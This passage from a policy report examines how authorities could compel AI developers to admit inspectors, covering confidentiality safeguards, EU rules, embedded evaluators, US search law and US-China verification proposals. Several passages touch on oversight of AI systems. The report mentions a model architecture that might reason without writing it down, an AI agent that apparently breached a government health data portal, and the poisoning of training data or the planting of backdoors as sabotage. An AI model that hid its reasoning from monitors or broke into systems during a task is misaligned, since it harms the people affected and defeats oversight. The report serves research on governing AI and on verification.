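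A government may also classify some of what a developer knows, such as whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on testing for this ability since 2024. A leak could help a hostile state, and the person responsible could go to prison. The developer cannot lawfully show classified details to an inspector who lacks security clearance. Often the inspector needs only the result of the test. If the inspector needs more, the authority has to send someone with clearance, and the agency that owns the secret has to agree.

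### What each protection costs the inspection

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access adds to each type of security risk. Permission to change a model's internals carried the most risk overall, because it could let someone remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Asking the model questions and seeing its test results each carried much less, but every type of access carried some risk. Test results, for example, rated high for accidental exposure, since they can reveal weaknesses that the developer has not fixed.

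The ratings are the experts' judgement, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. The ratings may not apply to government inspectors, because the project considered only private evaluators.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access. A state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns about anything it withholds in some other way. Nobody has yet used these rules in a real challenge inspection. At an AI company, the main weakness of managed access is that the developer decides which material is unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors could limit this by choosing some of the hidden passages at random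 and having one trusted colleague read them.

A viewing room is a simpler arrangement, in which inspectors read documents and code on the company's own computers, without phones or an internet connection, and leave with notes that both sides have checked. They cannot use their own software, and the company can see what interests them. A company supervisor in the room makes this worse, and an engineer who wants to report a problem is unlikely to do it in front of a colleague. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one idea in the negotiations between developers and evaluators was for company employees to watch embedded evaluators at work.

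In a secure computing environment, inspectors run tests on the developer's servers while software limits what data can leave. The limit can protect the weights and still let inspectors take out their test results. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the system lets out one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take 1,000 days, while 3,000 test transcripts of 50 kilobytes each would take up only 150 megabytes. This limit would not protect a training method that can be described on one page.

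A secure enclave keeps the developer's and the evaluators' data private from each other. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of which program it is running. The two sides agree on a program, the developer supplies encrypted weights, the evaluators supply encrypted test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that existing methods rarely consider the evaluators' privacy. However, evaluators who get a surprising answer can't follow it up until both sides approve a new program. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves.

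Cryptographic proofs reveal the least. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the model on a set of questions, and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But the proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 3,000 answers one after another would take 31 days, and frontier models are much larger. The proofs also cover only the questions that were put to the model.

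Vetting reduces the risk that an inspector will leak a secret, but it shrinks an already small pool of experts and takes time. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months, so the authority has to vet its inspectors well before it needs them. The authority also has to protect their accounts. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen credentials make every type of access more dangerous, and recommended that evaluators' accounts expire automatically. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

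Delayed publication lets inspectors examine a developer's secrets without describing them publicly until they have lost their value. Inspectors can still report to the authority immediately. But other researchers cannot check the evidence until it is published, and the public may need to know sooner than that whether the inspectors were right.

### The European rules on secrets

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (July 2026) covers most of these problems. It requires outside experts to declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and promise to keep secrets. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert has adequate information security. It can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect secrets, or if the provider clearly shows that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

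The regulation also protects companies' secrets from their rivals. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, but the Commission's file may contain a rival's secrets. The company itself therefore gets the documents the Commission cites, with the secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file in full, sometimes only at the Commission's offices, and may not tell the company what they read. They must report any job they take with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

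A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This makes it harder for a company to claim that everything is confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission can share the information with anyone else.

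The Commission can require a developer to switch off logs of the Commission's own access, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power conflicts with ordinary security advice. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions to protect against theft. Without a log, a developer might never learn that someone had got in with an expert's stolen password. The Commission could meet both concerns by having the log encrypted and letting an independent person open it if either side suspects a leak.

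### How embedded evaluation has gone

Anthropic has given METR more access than any developer is known to have given an outside evaluator, but less than Amodei's promise of employee-level access suggested. Reuters reported in October that METR's six embedded staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will consider sharing it if the stakes justify it. METR must keep the team's work from its other staff, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

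The missing details about the architecture could matter because some designs might let a model reason at length without writing anything down, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it is doing. Anthropic could disclose whether its design allows this without revealing the whole design.

Disputes have been more about what evaluators may publish than about what they may see. In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters found that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators published. One contract that Reuters saw could prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI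 said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

A week later, Anthropic announced three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier. Anthropic decides who moves up, so a new evaluator has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

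METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to study the pace of its research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot see much of the basis for the estimate.

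Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the company also refused a British House of Commons committee's request for the evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the committee's chair on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. A parliamentary committee is entitled to ask why only the company and its invited evaluator can see the evidence, but it has no practical way to penalise a refusal.

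Deep access still helped the public. In the published version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version and called a factor above two plausible overall. METR, which read both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the published version could not have compared the two.

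Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. This is a strong argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, but a weaker objection to confidential inspections, because an authority can act on evidence the public has not seen, as long as a judge can see it too.

OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there and publish two reports. According to thezvi, they cannot publish what they learn in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

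Employees may be reluctant to talk to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, inspectors who rely on interviews will learn less.

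### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its study of the company's research. It can afford this because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

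Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% a year to Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller and could come to depend on the contract. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better.

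Developers can influence evaluators through access as well as money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports her point. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

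A legal right of access would remove evaluators' fear of losing access, since a developer could not withdraw it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could do harm. That would settle most redaction disputes, because neither the company nor the evaluator would make the final decision.

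### American limits on business searches

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the contractor but made such warrants fairly easy to get. The agency could get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, and it did not have to notify the business first. A schedule for inspecting every frontier developer would be such a plan.

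The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars, it set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the unannounced searches must be necessary, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant.

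Frontier AI probably does not yet qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. But the Court also looked for a history of close regulation, and frontier developers in the United States have almost none.

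*Patel* is most relevant to automatic penalties. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could face up to six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they risked punishment. The review can be quick and is required only if the owner objects. If the police suspect tampering, they can guard the register until the hearing.

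An American law would therefore be vulnerable if it allowed a training run to be halted before the developer had a hearing, except in a real emergency. A safer law would require a quick court hearing before the halt and make the developer preserve its records in the meantime. Alternatively, the authority could get a warrant before making its demand. A judge would then already have reviewed the search, and a developer that turned the inspectors away could face contempt immediately.

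Counting a daily penalty from the original deadline would also be risky if the developer had objected in good faith. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Court ruled that a state cannot make penalties so heavy that companies dare not challenge a law. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing backdated penalties only when a judge finds that the objection had no reasonable basis. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the daily penalty could cover the time before a court ruled, so a company might raise the same complaint.

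### Fair reason or pretext?

A developer can fairly refuse when inspectors demand more access than they need to answer their question, or when they cannot keep its secrets safe. An authority asks for too much if it demands a copy of the weights when it could test the model on the developer's servers. The inspection should still go ahead on better terms. If the developer rejects every set of terms, its appeal to secrecy is probably a pretext.

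A sanction could turn on one test: did the developer offer another route that answers the same question? The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a similar duty on states that withhold something from inspectors. For an AI developer, it could work in four steps:

1. The authority states the question it wants to answer as well as the material it wants to see.
2. Within a few days, the developer identifies each secret at risk and proposes another way to answer the question.
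3. An independent reviewer decides whether the proposal would answer the question about as reliably and as quickly.
4. If it would, the authority has to accept it and no penalty applies. If it would not, or if the developer proposed nothing, the original demand stands and the sanction begins once the developer refuses it.

| Reason for refusing | Another route | Sign of a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| The weights could leak | Inspectors test the model on the developer's servers | The developer also refuses tests on its own servers |
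| The method is a trade secret | One vetted inspector reads the training record and reports only the answer | The developer rejects every inspector the authority names |
| The logs contain customers' data | Software replaces names with codes | The logs come from internal tests that involved no customers |
| The information is classified | An inspector with clearance sees it, or the agency confirms the result | The agency has not classified it |
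| The inspector also works for a rival | The authority sends somebody else | The developer objects to anyone who understands the subject |

The reviewer would need technical staff as well as lawyers to judge whether two kinds of evidence are equivalent, because equivalence depends on the question. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries could replace internal access for some questions but not for others.

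A developer could also use the test to stall by making one inadequate proposal after another. The law could prevent this by allowing only one proposal for each demand. The developer would then have a strong reason to make a good offer, because the reviewer could not ask for a better one.

Sometimes a developer cannot answer a question without revealing a secret. If an authority asks what is speeding up a developer's research, for example, a yes-or-no reply is not enough. The developer should then have to show the evidence to a few vetted inspectors, who could report their conclusion to the authority and keep the details out of the published version of their report. If the information is classified and the agency that owns it will not clear an inspector, the developer has not refused the request, and the authority should take up the dispute with the agency.

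## Can a state enforce access to developers in another country?

A state can pressure a foreign developer that wants to sell to its people, but it cannot send inspectors into the developer's offices abroad unless the other government agrees. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when it found that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Much of the evidence was presumably in the records of OpenAI, which is based in California.

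No court has power over both sides unless both accept it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between governments that have agreed to its jurisdiction, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments. Inspectors from a rival state may be spies, and even honest inspectors need to see the logs and code a spy would want. Sanctions such as sales bans also hurt the state that imposes them.

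The developer's own government may forbid it to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. American export controls can have a similar effect. Under the US Commerce Department's June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting European officials test two of its models.

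### Market access

The EU's main leverage over American developers is access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A provider from outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documents and must give them to the AI Office on request. The European Commission can test the model through an API without sending anyone to the US, and it can collect fines from the company's assets in Europe.

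A sales ban puts more pressure on a company in a larger market. If the company in the earlier examples makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, then after 13 days a ban there would cost it more than admitting inspectors would. In a country that provides 1% of its turnover, that would take more than eight months. These estimates are based on lost sales, and lost profits would build up more slowly. A country like Australia would therefore have more leverage if it acted with other countries.

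A state cannot use market access to pressure a developer that does not want to sell there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the Chinese government cannot threaten to ban them. Restricting market access also does little to control models that anyone can download. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the weights and run the model themselves.

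The threat of losing European sales is also weakest during training, because a developer has no sales to lose on a model it has not released. The Commission could threaten sales of the developer's existing models, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing makes such a threat legally uncertain. European officials can enter business premises only inside the EU.

A government that uses its large market as leverage also has to expect retaliation. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States. Europe depends on American models, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could cut off foreign users' access to one within an evening. The US government could do so again if it saw a European sales ban as an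 attack on American industry.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

Neither the United States nor China can use access to its market to force inspections of the other's leading developers, so any inspections would require an agreement between them. Arms-control agreements have often covered only what each side could observe from a distance. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. He doubts that a treaty could limit how fast AI improves itself, because a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. Power readings may help to tell the two apart, but they cannot show what a training run is for.

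AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier developers. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and telemetry on chip use. This is roughly what a company's own head of information security can see.

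The proposal relies on records that companies already keep. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records, then question the staff involved. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their own successors, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs are making models more capable. They could also limit how long agents work without supervision, and read the data used in post-training to see which abilities it is meant to improve.

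Sceptics of a slowdown say it has to wait for monitoring devices that protect trade secrets and that a hostile government cannot defeat, for example by extracting keys from a chip or altering its data with a laser. According to the proposal, human inspectors make such devices unnecessary. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades.

The comparison has a weakness because, unlike an inspector who counts warheads, one who reads a developer's code and messages learns how to build the product. According to the proposal, developers would become transparent to a competing country, but this would change little. Staff already move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on office chat systems, and governments can bribe employees or break into computers, so if a country raced ahead, its methods would leak to its rival anyway.

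This argument is stronger for general ideas than for details. A thief takes some risk and gets only pieces, while an inspector would have lawful access to everything at once. The leader would also give away more than it gained. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American developers must keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. The objection matters less once both countries have slowed down, since a stolen training method is worth less to a developer that isn't allowed to use it. But governments have to agree to inspections before the slowdown, when the secrets are worth most.

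### Could a country hide a laboratory?

Inspectors at known developers would not detect a secret one. AI Frontiers proposes searching for secret developers by auditing the few companies that make advanced chips, subtracting the chips at declared sites from the total, and checking satellite images and electricity use.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such methods work. It cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips could supply ten clusters of the size used in this report's examples.

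Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. In one study, a classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a small building. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

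Training runs at these sites could be well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, since 10,000 chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. Inspecting known developers would therefore slow the open race between the leading companies but could not rule out a smaller secret programme.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed published rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nonprofit warns that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less computation than many existing models used in training. The United States and China would make up its Executive Council and decide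 by consensus, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body's staff could examine all the code and training data under supervision, but inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. If the staff could not see enough of the data, the technical body could refuse the run for that reason alone. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at declared sites under continuous monitoring. If the technical body could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

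These rules are the draft's strongest means of enforcing access because they work like a licence, so a developer that stalls cannot start its training run.

The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit the team within 24 hours. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, by inspectors whom both it and the requesting country had approved. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

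The dispute procedure has the same flaw. A country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council may then require more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". But the Council decides by consensus, so it could take none of these steps against either founding member without that member's agreement.

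A member could, however, take Protective Actions on its own, such as cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It would need credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

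Refusing a challenge inspection does not by itself justify Protective Actions, because the article on those inspections is not on the list of breaches that do. Shutting monitors out of a declared data centre is on the list, but a country taking Protective Actions would still need evidence that the site was being used to pursue superintelligence. The draft therefore sets mild, automatic consequences for a developer that blocks routine checks and very severe ones for a secret programme, but a powerful country that refuses inspectors at a suspected site faces few certain consequences.

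The paper acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such a treaty and suggests building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### How the proposals compare

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including the draft treaty and the studies by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues. Two others, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would allow much larger training runs. The remaining three are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and studies of verification by Ben Harack and colleagues and by Akash Wasil and colleagues. The last column shows which measures an authority could use against a developer or country that refused access.

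| Proposal | Training banned above | On-site inspectors | Measures that could penalise a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Approval of each large run; remote shutdown of chips; export controls |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Chip licences that expire; export controls |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Yes | Approval of large runs; developer licences; kill switches |
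| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Not listed | Approval of large runs; developer licences; kill switches |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | No limit set | Yes | Chip licences that expire; kill switches; export controls |
| Harack and colleagues | No limit set | Yes | Chip licences that expire; approval of large runs |
| Baker and colleagues | No limit set | Yes | None listed |
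| Wasil and colleagues | No limit set | Yes | None listed |

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. The proposals differ much more on what an authority could withhold from a country that refuses and on the limit on training, which varies a thousandfold among the four that set one. The four that set no limit focus on verification, so they naturally cover penalties in less detail.

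Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows which tools each proposal contains but not how a government would use them, because it stops at the point where someone detects a violation. The draft treaty goes furthest beyond that point, with deadlines, a list of responses and conditions for ending the use of force. But it sets neither the size nor the start date of any economic sanction. Baker and colleagues suggest graduated responses, also without amounts. A government that wanted graduated and automatic sanctions would have to work out most of the schedule itself.

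### Who would declare a breach?

If one state can declare a breach on its own, it may do so for political reasons, and other states may dispute its right to do so, as they did when the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020. If both sides must agree, each can block a finding against itself. The PCAOB avoided this problem in its dispute with China because it was an American agency deciding who could use the American stock market. China would be unlikely to accept an American agency's judgement on its AI laboratories.

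The two governments could instead ask a joint technical team to record only facts, such as whether inspectors entered a site within 24 hours and saw the items on their list. Each government would publish in advance what it would do if the team found that they had not. Neither would then need the other's consent to impose a sanction, and the accused government would know which facts would end the sanction. The team's members might still disagree about whether the items were complete, so the list would have to be short and specific.

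### What states can withhold

The United States could cut off China's supply of chips, but it already withholds the best ones for competitive reasons. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said they have ordered few because China is building its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. The Commerce Department's November rules on overseas data centres also limit the chips that Chinese companies can rent. If China refused inspectors, the United States would therefore have little left to withhold. President Trump acknowledged the limits of withholding chips when he told reporters that if America does not sell them to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

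Chips would work better as a reward. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If it sold some of them in return for access, China would lose something it was using by later refusing. But the sales would also speed up the developers under inspection, so the United States would want limits on training in place first.

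Trade measures affect more companies and invite retaliation. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November chip rules, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions with its own. The US-China tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If the United States imposed a tariff over a refused inspection, China could limit rare earth exports and leave American factories short of parts.

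Suspending a country's benefits under an agreement is a narrower response. Under the draft treaty, sales of AI chips to members would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused, and its writers suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in the cloud. A member that refused inspectors could lose these benefits until it let them in. Countries other than the two main rivals would have to help, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

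A state can also stop admitting the other side's inspectors. Russia suspended American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, in August 2022, and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. In June 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia some of the missile data that the treaty required and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, describing these steps as proportionate and reversible. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocal withdrawal is easy to carry out and undo, but it only hurts a government that values what its inspectors see, and it leaves both sides with less information about each other.

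### Sabotage and force

AI Frontiers argues that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could still slow it down by disrupting its chip suppliers or interfering with its training runs, for example by poisoning the data or attacking the chips. Its model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Dan Hendrycks, who suggested Whole-Lab Inspection, had argued in 2025, together with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that the ease of sabotage already deters states from racing for a decisive lead. The draft treaty's writers likewise argue for stating the threat openly, since a government that knows what will happen is less likely to test it.

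The threat may work against a government that believes its rival can find and damage its data centres, but it also gives that government reasons to move its chips underground, spread them among smaller sites and keep foreigners out. Inspectors learn where the chips are and how power reaches them, which an attacker would also need to know. The draft treaty lists the fact that chips gathered at declared sites are easier to disable as an advantage, but a country that fears an attack may see this as the best reason to refuse.

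Covert sabotage is also a poor sanction. A developer can end a penalty by complying only if it knows that it is being penalised and why, and a secret attack on a training run reveals neither. A company whose run failed because of an ordinary software fault might blame a foreign government, and its own government might retaliate. Sabotage could also do permanent damage, unlike a halt, because a hidden backdoor in a model might remain after the dispute ended and make the model more dangerous to everyone.

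Sinha describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that casts doubt on this kind of pressure. In one of its four scenarios, the leader pauses and the country behind it sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't end it. The model is a simplified two-player game, but it suggests that sharing evidence of dangerous incidents might do more to make inspections acceptable than threatening to break a rival's machines.

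An attacker can state the conditions under which it will stop using open military force, as the draft treaty requires, but it cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or the deaths of the people inside. The treaty's ban on retaliation would be hard to rely on after an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Force might deter a smaller country from starting a secret programme. But using it because the United States or China turned inspectors away would be far out of proportion, and neither government would be likely to believe the threat.

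### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The announcement did not specify the channel's form, which institutions would run it or how they would respond to an incident (Fakti, *US, China set up AI incident hotline*, 2026).

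Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

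Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that nobody has published their content or a date for negotiating them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

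None of the published terms gives either country a right to inspect the other's developers or sets a penalty for refusing information. A government that received an incident report through the new channel would have no right to see the logs behind it. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely while he is president.

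Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. This is the closest the talks have come to inspection. If each government tested its own developers' models by the same methods and exchanged the results, they could compare models without admitting foreign inspectors. But each would have to trust the other's results, and neither could check whether a developer in the other country had kept its strongest model out of the tests.
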